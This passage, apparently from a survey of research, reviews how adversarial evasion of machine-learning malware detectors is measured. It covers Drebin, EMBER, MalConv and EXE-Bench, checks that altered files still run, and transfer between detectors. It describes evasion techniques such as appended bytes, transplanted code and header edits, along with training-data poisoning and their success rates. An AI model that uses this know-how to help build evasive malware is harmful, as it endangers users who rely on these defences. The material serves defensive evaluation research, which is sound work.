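Drebin and APIGraph are research detectors. DroidBreaker's rate against Drebin is flat after 20 queries, so a higher limit would probably change little. AdvDroidZero's rate was still rising at 40 queries, so a limit of 500 might give a very different figure. The first two rows are both for Drebin, and a tester who had only AdvDroidZero would think it far more robust than it is.

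The manipulation budget is harder to interpret for malware than for images. In image recognition it represents what a person would fail to notice, but nobody inspects a program's bytes by eye in the same way. For malware it can represent growth in file size, the risk of breaking the program, or the risk of arousing suspicion. Studies also measure it in different units. EXE-Bench counts edited bytes, while Scano and colleagues allow up to 50 changed features in their white-box tests and up to 300 changes in their query tests.

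*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) shows how measuring an attack budget in the wrong unit can mislead. The paper describes attacks on Drebin and Sec-SVM. Drebin is a linear model that adds up a weight for each feature an app contains, such as a permission or a web address. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features.

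Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading Drebin, but the resulting apps differed little in size and other general statistics. One transplanted component can carry many features at once, so adding the extra features takes the attacker little effort. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how robust Sec-SVM is.

### Changing the features or changing the program

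Pierazzi and colleagues study why feature-space attacks are hard to turn into problem-space attacks, and attribute much of the difficulty to what they call side-effect features.

If $z$ is the original program, $x$ its features and $T$ the series of changes made to it, then

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\varphi$ is the calculation that turns a program into features, $\delta$ is the change in features that the attacker wanted, and $\eta$ is every other change in features that came with it. The last term contains the side-effect features.

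Suppose a detector adds up weights and flags any app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores 1.0. In feature space, a tester adds a harmless-looking web address with a weight of −1.5, which lowers the score to −0.5, so the detector misses the app. In a real app, the component that contains the address also needs a permission with a weight of +0.8, which raises the score to 0.3, so the detector flags the app. A side effect like this permission could also have a negative weight and help the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues note that the attacker usually can't know in advance whether it will help or hurt.

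Scano and colleagues measured the side effects by repairing the software of Pierazzi and colleagues, which no longer worked properly, and running it against Drebin and Sec-SVM. The attack was expected to change an average of 5.0 features against Drebin and 13.3 against Sec-SVM. The finished apps differed from the originals in 20.7 and 26.6 features, mostly because the transplantation tool imported supporting code that was left out of the expected figures. DroidBreaker, which inserts or hides individual items, needed to change 1.0 and 6.2 features, as few as an attack that edits the feature values directly.

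Pierazzi and colleagues argue that it is generally infeasible for an attacker to predict side effects in domains like software, where neither the features nor the constraints have a convenient formula. Scano and colleagues reply that for Drebin, simple text matching is enough to work out which features each change affects. This is convincing because Drebin's features record whether named items are present. The same approach would be harder to apply to the EMBER features, since adding one string to a Windows file also changes the byte counts, the file size and probably the entropy table.

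Despite these gaps, a feature-space attack is useful as a quick first test. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasive program can exist only if evasive feature values exist within the same constraints. If a complete search finds no such values for a file, no real version of that file can evade the detector. Recall under a feature-space attack can therefore be a lower limit on recall against real files.

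This limit holds only if the search is thorough and the constraints are loose enough. A feature-space test that only allows adding features doesn't measure how well a detector resists an attacker who can also remove or hide them, as DroidBreaker does.

Evasive feature values don't guarantee that an evasive program exists. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that one does exist if the attacker can also produce every permitted combination of feature values by modifying the original file. An attacker can do this with images, by setting each pixel separately, but rarely with programs. A detector with 20% recall in feature space may therefore have much higher recall on real files.

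### Four constraints on a real file

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that the designer of a problem-space attack should state. The table gives these for their own attack on Android detectors and for an attack on MalConv in which Kolosnjaji and colleagues added bytes to the end of Windows files.

| Constraint | What the designer states | Bytes added to a Windows file | Code transplanted into an Android app |
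|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which changes the attacker can make | Adding bytes at the end | Adding code from harmless apps, removing nothing |
| Preserved behaviour | What must stay the same, and how tests show it | The program never uses the added bytes | The added code is written so that it never runs |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Which clean-up steps the changes survive | Fails if the defender removes unused bytes | Designed to survive the removal of unused code |
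| Plausibility | Whether the file would look genuine to an analyst | Not considered | The code comes from real apps |

The result applies only to the kinds of changes the test allowed. Pierazzi and colleagues only added code, partly because removing any could damage the malware. They also limited how many permissions an app could gain and barred it from gaining any that Android labels dangerous, because many new permissions would look suspicious.

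Preprocessing is anything a defender does to a file before the model reads it. An altered file $T(z)$ is robust to a clean-up step $A$ when $A(T(z)) = T(z)$, meaning that the step leaves the file unchanged. The MalConv attack fails this condition because a defender could strip the extra bytes and recover the original file. Pierazzi and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier Android attack that added entries to the manifest, since a defender can look for permissions that the code never uses.

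Low recall under such an attack shows that the model is weak, but one computationally light step before the model might restore most of the recall. A tester should check whether the system includes such a step before concluding that the attack endangers its users.

Pierazzi and colleagues also compared their evasive apps with harmless apps on size and several other statistics, and most fell within the usual range. They call this comparison qualitative, and no automatic test can settle whether an analyst would become suspicious. Other researchers have asked people to judge altered source code instead. Plausibility matters less if nobody will examine the file by hand, but a tester who assumes this should say so.

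The experiment used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Drebin caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, which gives clean recalls of about 90% and 69%. Pierazzi and colleagues altered only the apps that each detector had caught, and left out those on which the transplantation tool crashed. Every altered app evaded the detector, so recall under attack was zero on these apps if they still worked.

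### How testers check that a file still works

No general method can decide whether two programs behave the same. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count an altered program as equivalent to the original if both give the same results on a set of tests. An altered program that passes may still behave differently in ways the tests don't cover.

The weakest check examines the file without running it. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tests altered Windows files for a valid file structure, intact sections, a valid import table and entropy within set bounds. The files passed these checks 87% to 96% of the time. One results column covers attacks that preserved functionality, but its figures match the attack success rate multiplied by the pass rate (for example, 28.7% × 94.2% = 27.0%). No file had to run to be counted.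 A file with a valid structure can still crash when run, so the pass rates give an upper limit on the share of files that work.

A smoke test installs a program, and sometimes starts it, to check for obvious failures. Pierazzi and colleagues smoke-tested their altered apps on an Android emulator. They acknowledged that the test could not explore every path through an app and used it only to show that they had not damaged the app's basic structure. Their main argument was that the apps had to keep their original behaviour because the added code could never run.

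Comparing traces is a stronger check. The tester runs the original and the altered program in the same conditions and compares the system functions each one calls. Scano and colleagues did this on a physical phone, partly because some malware behaves differently when it detects an emulator. A tool worked through each app's screens in a fixed order for four minutes. An altered app passed if it caused no fatal error, if none of the injected code ran, and if it called every monitored function that the original called.

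They applied this check to their own attack and to three earlier ones, including ADE, a 2020 attack that rewrites code. Each column of the table uses a stricter criterion than the one before it.

| Attack | Passed a smoke test | Ran without errors in the logs | Made the same calls as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker, white-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker, queries only | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
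| Pierazzi and colleagues, original software | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

ADE's results show that an app can pass a smoke test and still not work properly. All 100 apps passed, but when Scano and colleagues examined 50 of them further, 30 crashed and only eight behaved like the originals. ADE could not rebuild any app from the newer datasets, so the tests used apps that its developers had published.

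The attack of Pierazzi and colleagues was safe by construction, but the original software built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. After the first repair, all the apps installed but failed when started. The second repair fixed this, but 18 of the 50 apps still made different calls. Scano and colleagues explain that although the added code doesn't run, the conditions guarding it do, and they can affect what the app does next.

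These results don't necessarily contradict the original smoke test. Scano and colleagues ran the software years later, on a phone with Android 11 and on a different selection of apps, so changes in Android or in the tools may explain some of the failures. They also have an interest in the outcome, because they are comparing their own attack with its rivals. The samples are small. By the usual approximation, the margin of error is about 8 points for 46 of 50 (92%) and about 14 points for 28 of 50 (56%). The large differences in the table are still too big for sampling error to explain. For the twice-repaired attack, Scano and colleagues report 32 of 50 in their table but 38 in their text.

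The checking tools can also report a failure that the attack did not cause. Scano and colleagues traced two of DroidBreaker's four failures to the tool that unpacks and rebuilds apps, because the same apps also broke when rebuilt unchanged. In the other two, the monitoring tool could not record the full list of calls. A tester can identify rebuilding failures by rebuilding every original app unchanged and running it as a control.

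Some programs also behave differently from one run to the next, for example because they wait for a server or make random choices. *Tarallo* ran each original and each altered program five times in a sandbox for Windows malware and found that the altered malware kept its behaviour in 89% of cases. An earlier study of the same kind of attack had reported 100%.

Trace comparison can also pass a broken file, because it has the usual limits of dynamic analysis. If the malware recognises the sandbox, or its control server has shut down, the original and modified versions may both do nothing harmful, so their traces match. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping only malware whose original does something harmful during the test, but a short run may still never reach the broken function.

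Scano and colleagues' method checks that each monitored function appears in the altered app's trace, but by their description it doesn't compare the data passed to those functions. An app that still opened a network connection but used a garbled address could pass.

Scano and colleagues excluded packed apps, to avoid crashes unrelated to the attack, and chose apps that suited the phone's version of Android. Their breakage rates therefore apply to malware that is relatively easy to rebuild and run, and packed malware might break more often.

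Correcting for altered apps that no longer work changes the score, by an amount that depends on the tester's method. AdvDroidZero's evasion rate against Drebin was 84% after 40 queries on the older of the two datasets. Scano and colleagues adjust it to 48% by multiplying it by the average share of AdvDroidZero's altered apps that still worked. This assumes that the apps that evaded the detector broke as often as all the altered apps did. They may have broken more often, because an app that needed many changes to get past the detector had more chances to break. Running every evasive app would remove the assumption, but at four minutes per run this would take far longer than the attack.

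## How far does recall fall in like-for-like tests?

Most studies of recall under attack train their own detectors on their own files, so a reader often can't tell whether a gap between two published figures comes from the detectors or the tests. Ponte and colleagues removed many of these differences in EXE-Bench by training 30 Windows detectors on the same files, attacking them with the same methods and scoring them the same way.

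### Thirty detectors, one training set

The training files came from the 2017 edition of EMBER. That dataset contains features extracted from programs rather than the programs themselves, so Ponte and colleagues fetched the programs from VirusTotal. They recovered 399,992 of the 400,000 malicious files and 349,994 of the 400,000 harmless ones, then split them at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

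The 30 detectors come from six designs. One is the EMBER tree model. Four are neural networks that read a sequence of bytes and differ in depth and in how much of a file they read. These networks include MalConv, NGramConv and BBDnn. The sixth, ResNet18, is an image classifier that receives each program as a 256-by-256-pixel greyscale picture. Each design supplies one detector, and the other 24 are certifiable versions of the four byte-reading networks, six of each.

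For the attacks, Ponte and colleagues took 5,000 malware files from the test set. They used only files that a packing detector had not flagged, because altering a packed program might break it. The files date from the same period as the training data, which favours the detectors.

Each of the three kinds of query attack tests a different weakness:

- The first overwrites most of the old DOS header, so it tests whether a detector relies on a few bytes that the program does not need.
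- The second inserts up to 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section.
- The third adds sections copied from harmless programs, from five sections up to fifty, and can add megabytes. It tests whether ordinary content can outweigh the malicious part.

Afterwards they ran every altered file through all the other detectors as well, whether or not it had evaded its original target.

Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1. $P$ is the F1 on unaltered test files. $T$ is the F1 on files dated 2019 to 2022, to measure the effect of drift. $R$ is the area under the curve of detection rate against manipulation budget. $I$ measures speed as $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the average number of seconds the detector needs per file on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The overall score is the plain average:

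$$S = \frac{P + T + R + I}{4}$$

### Clean scores hardly differ and robustness scores do

| Detector | What it reads | Clean F1 ($P$) | Later files ($T$) | Robustness ($R$) | Speed ($I$) | Overall ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | Features of the whole file | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 102,400 bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 2,000,000 bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
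| NGramConv | 512,000 bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | The file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

On unaltered files, the five detectors' F1 scores are within 0.02 of each other. At a false positive rate of 1% and with this mix of files, an F1 of 0.99 means a clean recall of about 99%, and an F1 of 0.97 means about 95%. MalConv ties with the trees on unaltered files, so someone choosing by clean F1 alone might well pick it, but under attack it scores 0.18 and the trees score 0.80.

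The fourth byte-reading network, which also takes 512,000 bytes, has a robustness score of 0.01 too, but it was a poor detector even before any attack. Its clean F1 was only 0.78 and fell to 0.03 on later files.

Subtracting one column from the other does not give the fall in recall, because $P$ covers packed and unpacked files, both malicious and harmless, while $R$ covers only unpacked malware and averages over budgets. Ponte and colleagues do not publish clean recall on the 5,000 files, so the exact fall is unknown. For MalConv and ResNet18, the gap is far too wide for this to change the conclusion. It matters more for the trees and BBDnn, where part of the missing fifth could be malware that the detector did not catch even before the attack.

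The overall score can also mislead readers who care mainly about attacks. About three-quarters of MalConv's 0.67 comes from its clean F1 and its speed. One certifiable version of BBDnn has a robustness score of 0.61, more than three times MalConv's, but ranks 22nd of 30 overall because it takes about three seconds per file and so gets 0.05 for speed. Speed has the largest influence on the ranking of the four scores, and when Ponte and colleagues dropped it from the average, that detector moved up to fourth. Their online dashboard lets users change the weights.

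### Why the trees held up

The tree model came first on clean files, on later files and under attack. Ponte and colleagues credit this to the expert knowledge of Windows programs used to choose its EMBER features, and conclude that, with about 600,000 training files, networks that learn from raw bytes have not yet caught up.

EXE-Bench has only one feature-based detector, however, so it cannot separate the effect of the features from the effect of the trees. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) could separate them in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* because they trained several kinds of model on the EMBER features and again on 40 features of their own. They chose features that an attacker without the malware's source code would find hard to reduce, such as the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs of a removed signature. The training set held 12,000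 malicious and 12,000 harmless files, and the test malware came from different families than the training malware.

For each model, they ran eight query attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malware files that the model had caught. The robustness column below gives the share of those files that the model still caught under all eight attacks, which is its worst-case recall on them. (Their text defines robustness as the share that evaded the model, but they describe a model at 100% as never evaded.) The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

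| Model | EMBER features: AUC | EMBER features: robustness | 40 features: AUC | 40 features: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |

On the EMBER features, the boosted trees were no more robust than the neural network. The seven-point gap between them is within sampling error for 200 files per model. So the trees' lead in EXE-Bench probably comes more from the features than from the type of model. But the EMBER features alone don't make a model robust, since k-nearest neighbours, which labels a file by its most similar training files, missed every attacked file.

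The choice of features made a much larger difference. Adding content to a file dilutes the EMBER features that summarise the whole file, but it can only increase a count of imported functions. Gimenez and colleagues argue that designers should avoid features that can be diluted.

With Gimenez and colleagues' 40 features, the boosted trees lost five points of AUC, and the practical loss may be larger. AUC averages over all false positive rates, including ones that no company would accept, and the researchers do not report recall at a fixed low rate. Their robustness figure also excludes malware that a model missed before the attack, so a detector built on 40 features could keep 99% of its detections under attack and still miss too much malware.

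### BBDnn: robustness or a blind spot?

BBDnn is the exception among the raw-byte detectors. Ponte and colleagues suggest that its short input may explain this. It reads only about 100 KB, so when an attack adds many sections, much of the added content lies beyond the part it reads, and a larger budget no longer helps the attacker. The detection curves are consistent with this explanation, since the trees do better at smaller budgets and BBDnn overtakes them only after the attack has added a few megabytes. The nearly equal scores of 0.80 and 0.79 don't show that difference.

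Input length can't be the whole explanation, because MalConv reads almost four times as much as NGramConv and still has the higher score. BBDnn also has more layers than either, and it combines each filter's strongest response with its average response, whereas the other two keep only the strongest. To separate these causes, a tester would have to train BBDnn with a longer input, or MalConv with a shorter one, and repeat the attacks.

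Whether to call BBDnn robust depends on the definition. Gimenez and colleagues offer a formal one. Let $M$ be the set of changes an attacker can make, $\varphi$ the step that turns a program into the model's input, $f$ the model's score and $\tau$ the threshold. The detector is robust against $M$ if, for every program $P$ and every program $P'$ that the changes in $M$ can make from it,

$$f(\varphi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(P')) \ge \tau$$

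The definition requires that no permitted change turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one. It sets no limit on how many bytes may change, because a malware author has little reason to care about the number as long as the program works.

BBDnn reads only the first 100 KB of a file, so adding content beyond that point does not change $\varphi(P)$. The detector therefore meets the condition for such additions, however large they are, which helps a defender who faces attacks of this type. But the condition covers only the changes in $M$ and does not account for how good the detector is without an attack. BBDnn cannot use evidence past 100 KB, and the attack tests cannot measure that loss. Its clean F1 of 0.97 suggests that for malware from 2017 the first 100 KB usually held enough evidence. Its score on later files was 0.67, against 0.78 for the trees, though drift affects all the detectors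 and EXE-Bench does not isolate the effect of input length.

The 0.79 is good evidence about large additions but weak evidence about changes inside the part of the file that BBDnn reads. Two of the three attacks make changes there, but these are small and barely affect the score. Original file size probably matters too. If a program is shorter than 100 KB, some of the added sections will fall within the input, and if it is much longer, perhaps none will. Reporting the detection rate separately for small and large files would show how much protection comes from the cut-off.

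MalConv's result needs a different explanation. Its pooling step keeps only the strongest responses, so added content can only raise the pooled values. This is not enough to protect the model, because the layers after pooling may treat a higher value as a sign that the file is harmless. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) explains this weakness in Android detectors. A filter that responds to text typical of ordinary software would have that effect, and the final layers could then classify the file as harmless even though the malicious evidence is still present.

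A detector is protected against every possible addition only if adding content to a file never lowers its final score. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector can be rewritten in a form with this property. Harmless-looking content can then no longer count in a file's favour, which makes it harder to avoid false alarms on legitimate programs. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier detector of this type that lost about 13% of its detection rate.

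ResNet18 failed even against the two smallest attacks. Ponte and colleagues explain that cutting a program into rows to make a picture places unrelated bytes next to each other, so a network designed to find shapes in photographs has no meaningful shapes to find. Content added by an attack tends to form a solid block in the picture, which disrupts the patterns the network did learn. They advise against using such detectors in products.

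### What EXE-Bench leaves out

The certifiable detectors faced only transfer attacks, which are built against other models, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. Their robustness scores, which range from 0.04 to 0.62, may therefore be too high. They would still trail the leading detectors, since direct attacks could only have lowered their scores. But the difference in attacks weakens comparisons between certifiable and ordinary versions of the same network. NGramConv scores 0.06 and one of its certifiable versions scores 0.15, although only NGramConv was attacked directly.

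The other six detectors faced both kinds of attack. If the score weights all altered files equally, about five-sixths of each detector's score comes from files made to attack one of the other five. A file optimised to evade ResNet18 may be no harder for the tree model to detect than the original file. The tree model's score of 0.80 could therefore be much higher than its recall on files optimised to evade it, and its worst-case recall would be lower still. The published scores do not report recall on those files separately.

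Ponte and colleagues also left out adversarially trained detectors, which are trained specifically to resist attack. The fastest published method they knew of took 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and their own training set is twice that size. Some of the attacks needed for adversarial training are also not public. They excluded transformers because training them takes too much memory, and detectors that analyse disassembled code because disassemblers struggle with packed or obfuscated programs. EXE-Bench therefore ranks detectors that a small laboratory can train.

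The three attacks used by Ponte and colleagues change the header or add content, leaving the malicious instructions as they were. The team passed over one method that rewrites code because it requires a commercial disassembler, and another collection of attacks because it is known to corrupt files. A detector that recognises malware by particular instruction sequences would do well in this test but might do badly against an attacker who replaces those sequences. The robustness scores are therefore best treated as upper limits. Attacks that rewrite code could also change the ranking, since they would affect different features.

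### An easy target

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report results that look far worse for the same kind of tree model. They wanted to publish a large collection of altered malware for others to use in training and testing. They started from two public sets of Windows malware, one labelled by family and the other by type, such as spyware or dropper, and altered the files with five existing generators in six configurations. Three configurations optimised their files against the EMBER model of 2018, one against MalConv, one against a model that came with its generator, and one against the newer EMBER2024 model. They kept one version of each file, normally the one that the 2018 model scored lowest, with a preference for files that had grown by no more than half.

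The family set ended up with 44,347 altered files and the type set with 33,596. The headline evasion rates against the 2018 model, 98.35% and 92.20%, apply to only some of those files.

| | Family set | Type set |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recall of the 2018 model | 42.1% | 73.4% |
| Original files it caught | 18,750 | 25,204 |
| Of these, evaded after alteration | 18,441 (98.35%) | 23,239 (92.20%) |
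| All altered files | 44,347 | 33,596 |
| Altered files it flagged | 3,310 (7.5%) | 2,183 (6.5%) |
| Of these, files it had missed before alteration | 3,001 | 218 |

The 2018 model missed more than half of the family set before any files were altered, and the 98.35% evasion rate covers only the files it originally caught. Across the whole set, recall fell 35 points, from 42.1% to 7.5%. Most of the remaining detections were accidental. In 3,001 cases, the alteration raised the score of a file the model had originally missed, so that it was now flagged. All of those files came from generators that had optimised them against a different model. On the type set, recall fell 67 points, from 73.4% to 6.5%. This drop was larger than on the family set, despite a lower evasion rate, because the model originally caught a larger share of the type set.

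The threshold also made evasion easier. Košťál and Jureček used 0.871, which Anderson and Roth had chosen to keep the 2017 model's false positive rate under 0.1%. Košťál and Jureček did not recheck it for the 2018 model, and they acknowledge that the false positive rate may differ. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, as in EXE-Bench, would normally be lower and let fewer malicious files through.

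Košťál and Jureček also did not check that the altered files still work, and the tests on Android apps in the previous section show how many can fail that check. One generator sometimes returned the same output for different inputs (2,143 times in the type set) or returned the input unchanged (443 times). They found and replaced these files during a final check, but that check would have missed a new file that was valid in form but no longer worked.

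### Newer detectors on the same malware

EMBER2024 was a much harder target. Its recall on the unaltered family set was 97.6%, compared with 42.1% for the 2018 model. Košťál and Jureček say that generators had a "relatively low" success rate against it, and that none of those they tried seemed able to evade advanced detectors within reasonable limits on time and file size. They do not give an evasion rate. The configuration that targeted EMBER2024 supplied 8.05% of the family set and 4.74% of the type set, but these shares don't show how often it succeeded, because Košťál and Jureček selected the final collection mainly by the 2018 model's score. The published dataset includes an EMBER2024 score for each altered file, so other researchers can calculate recall at a threshold of their choice.

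Two differences may explain why the newer model is harder to evade. Joyce and colleagues trained it on files from September 2023 to September 2024, so its training data includes more recent malware and probably relatives of the test files. They also added features that cover areas evasion tools often change. The model now receives every field of the DOS header, the size of each section relative to the whole file, and 88 measurements of errors and warnings that appear when software parses the file. Košťál and Jureček did not test the two explanations separately.

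A more recent detector also has a wider margin for error. If it gives a malware file a score of 0.99, an attacker has to lower that score a long way, whereas a detector that has drifted may give the same file 0.88, just above the threshold. In the type set, scores fell least for the files that the 2018 model had scored highest.

To test antivirus engines, Košťál and Jureček submitted files to VirusTotal, which ran 70 engines at the time. They looked separately at ten leading products, which they chose from a February 2026 comparative test and did not name. Most of the ten resisted the altered files well, but some did not, and certain engines outside the ten were highly vulnerable. The paper reports these results only in charts of each engine's detection rates, so there is no overall recall to compare with the 98.35%. The engines on VirusTotal may also run with different settings from the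 products customers install.

In another experiment in the same work, Košťál and Jureček measured how evasion depends on the target model. They trained new tree models on malware from their own source sets, using the same EMBER features. In the family set, the 2018 model missed 92.5% of all altered files, while the new model missed 26.1% of those held back for testing. For the type set, the figures were 93.5% and 72.9%.

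Part of this improvement is not real, because the family set has only 17 families with many similar files, and the new model could recognise near-copies of its training data. When Košťál and Jureček tested it on the type set, its clean recall was only 27.5%. The altered files were also optimised for other models, which makes this a transfer attack. On the more varied type set, the fall from 93.5% to 72.9% is smaller and easier to believe. An evasion rate above 90% against the 2018 model therefore partly reflects the detector's age, and the same files could evade a current detector much less often.

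These experiments also show that a detector can keep a high score on ordinary files while missing far more altered malware. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware, labelled as harmless, to the family model's training data, where it made up 0.5% of the total. The evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8%, while the F1 on ordinary test files stayed at 0.996.

### Three results for one kind of detector

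Gradient-boosted trees on EMBER features appear in all three studies, with very different results.

| | Ponte and colleagues | Gimenez and colleagues | Košťál and Jureček |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained on about 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier | Trained on 24,000 files | Ready-made model from 2018 |
| Malware | 5,000 unpacked files from the training period | 200 files the model had caught | 43,954 files the model had caught |
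| Threshold | FPR of 1% | Not reported | 0.871, meant for an FPR under 0.1% |
| Attacks | Header changes and added content | Eight query attacks, 60 seconds each | Five generators, mostly the best result per file |
| What the figure counts | Average detection rate over budgets | Files that resisted every attack | Files whose chosen version was still flagged |
| Result | 0.80 | 75% | 1.65% (family set), 7.80% (type set) |

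The first two figures are close partly by coincidence. Worst-case recall is stricter than an average over budgets, but excluding malware that the model missed from the start makes the measure more lenient. The third figure is lower for several reasons: an old model, a high threshold, more varied attacks (some of which pack the file or replace instructions), a choice among several versions of each file, and no check for broken files. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

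A tester could begin to find out by running the published files through the tree model from EXE-Bench at that model's own threshold. If most of the files evaded that model too, the variety of the attacks would be the likelier cause. If few did, the likelier cause would be the age of the target.

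## Do samples that evade one detector evade others?

A transfer test takes samples made to evade one detector, the surrogate, and runs them on another, the target. If evasion carried over easily, an attacker could prepare malware without ever querying the target.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning-based Malware Detection*, define the transfer rate as

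$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{N_v}{N_s}$$

where $N_s$ is the number of altered files that evade the surrogate and $N_v$ is how many of those also evade the target.

Suppose a tester alters 1,000 files that both detectors catch, and every altered file that evades the target also evades the surrogate. If 400 evade the surrogate and 100 of those evade the target, the transfer rate is 25% and the target's recall under attack is 90%. If a weaker attack gets only ten files past the surrogate and nine of those past the target, the transfer rate is 90%, but the target's recall is 99.1%. A reader therefore needs $N_s$ as well as the transfer rate. The tester should start with malware that both detectors catch, because otherwise a file that the target missed even before it was altered could count as a transfer.

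In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) use a different ratio, the attack's success rate on the target divided by its success rate on the surrogate. If 60 of 100 files evade the surrogate and 30 of the other 40 evade the target, this ratio is 0.5, even though no file evaded both.

### Why an evasion carries over

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derive the conditions for transfer from the gradients of the two models. An attack tries to raise the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its verdict is. For malware, their loss is the negative of the model's score, so raising the loss lowers the score. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise.

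Let $g$ be the target's gradient and $\theta$ the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. Suppose the attack may move the input a distance $\varepsilon$, and the loss is close to a straight line over that distance. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient then raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert$$

The right-hand side is the rise that a white-box attack on the target would produce. The two sides are equal when the gradients point the same way.

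For example, a surrogate might give two features weights of 3 and 4, while the target gives them weights of 4 and 3. Both gradients have length 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.96. The change of length 1 that lowers the surrogate's score most lowers it by 5 and the target's by 4.8. If the target's weights were 4 and −3, the cosine would be 0 and the same change would not affect the target's score.

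Demontis and colleagues draw three factors from this analysis. The first is the size of the target's gradient, which limits what any attack can achieve, so a target that reacts sharply to small changes is vulnerable whatever the surrogate. The second is gradient alignment, the cosine in the formula, which determines how much of that maximum a transferred sample reaches. The third is the variability of the loss landscape, which is how much the surrogate's loss changes after retraining on other files from the same source. If it changes a lot, the attack may find a weak spot that exists only in that copy of the surrogate. Simpler models vary less and were better surrogates on average in the evasion tests.

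Evasive samples should transfer better between detectors with similar models, features and training data. Models of the same design that learn from similar files tend to give weight to the same evidence. In a test on handwritten digits, attacks built on surrogate models trained on a fifth of the data transferred about as well as attacks built on surrogates trained on all of it. Features matter because a change to something the target does not measure cannot affect its score. *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021), which proposes a way to test malware detectors, assumes that detectors with similar feature extraction rely on some of the same features. Consistent with this assumption, *MAB-Malware* (2020) reports relatively high transfer between two unnamed antivirus products that both treat the number of sections in a file as important.

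Demontis and colleagues repeated their experiment on Android malware, with 1,000 malicious apps and an attack that could add up to 30 features to each. They set every threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.5%. The main findings held, except that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were much more robust than they had been on digits. An attack that adds only a few features is unlikely to affect every tree.

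Transfer also depends on when the attack stops. Another model may well detect a sample that has only just crossed the surrogate's threshold. Demontis and colleagues pushed each sample as far past the threshold as the budget allowed, which makes it more likely to transfer. A test that stops at the first success may therefore understate the risk of transfer.

### Three detectors that read files differently

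Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, made samples against each of three Windows detectors and tested every set on all three. The first two detectors were MalConv and a random forest trained on EMBER features. The third was ssdeep, a similarity hash, which gives nearly identical files similar short codes. It flags a file whose code is close to that of known malware.

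The researchers withheld the file headers from the models, so the forest had only four groups of EMBER features: byte counts, the entropy table, text strings and section properties. They altered the program code by moving blocks of it or replacing instructions with equivalent ones. The attack on MalConv was white-box, and the attacks on the other two used only their outputs. The table shows recall before and after the alteration.

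| Samples made against | Malware files | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 2,765 | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| Random forest | 1,148 | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep | 1,889 | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

Each detector lost the most on the samples made against it. Salman and colleagues conclude that samples crafted for one detector are generally less effective against others, especially when the detectors are built differently. The table supports this for the samples made against MalConv, but the evidence is weaker for the other two sets.

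The forest's recall fell ten points on samples made against ssdeep. Salman and colleagues call this a minimal impact, but the attack aimed at the forest itself lowered its recall by only 14 points, on a different set of files. A fairer comparison uses the 606 malware files for which all three attacks finished. The forest caught 441 of them before alteration, 375 after the attack on MalConv and 370 after the attack on the forest. Samples made against MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, therefore hurt the forest almost as much as samples made against the forest. The direct attack was weak on these files, so the forest's small losses on samples made against other detectors may not mean that it resists attacks well.

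Of the 3,362 malware files in the test set, the attack finished on only 82% for MalConv, 34% for the forest and 56% for ssdeep. The attack counted as finished if the file evaded the detector, or if there were no changes left to try, within three hours and 20 rounds. Salman and colleagues discarded the other files and acknowledge that some might have evaded detection with more time.

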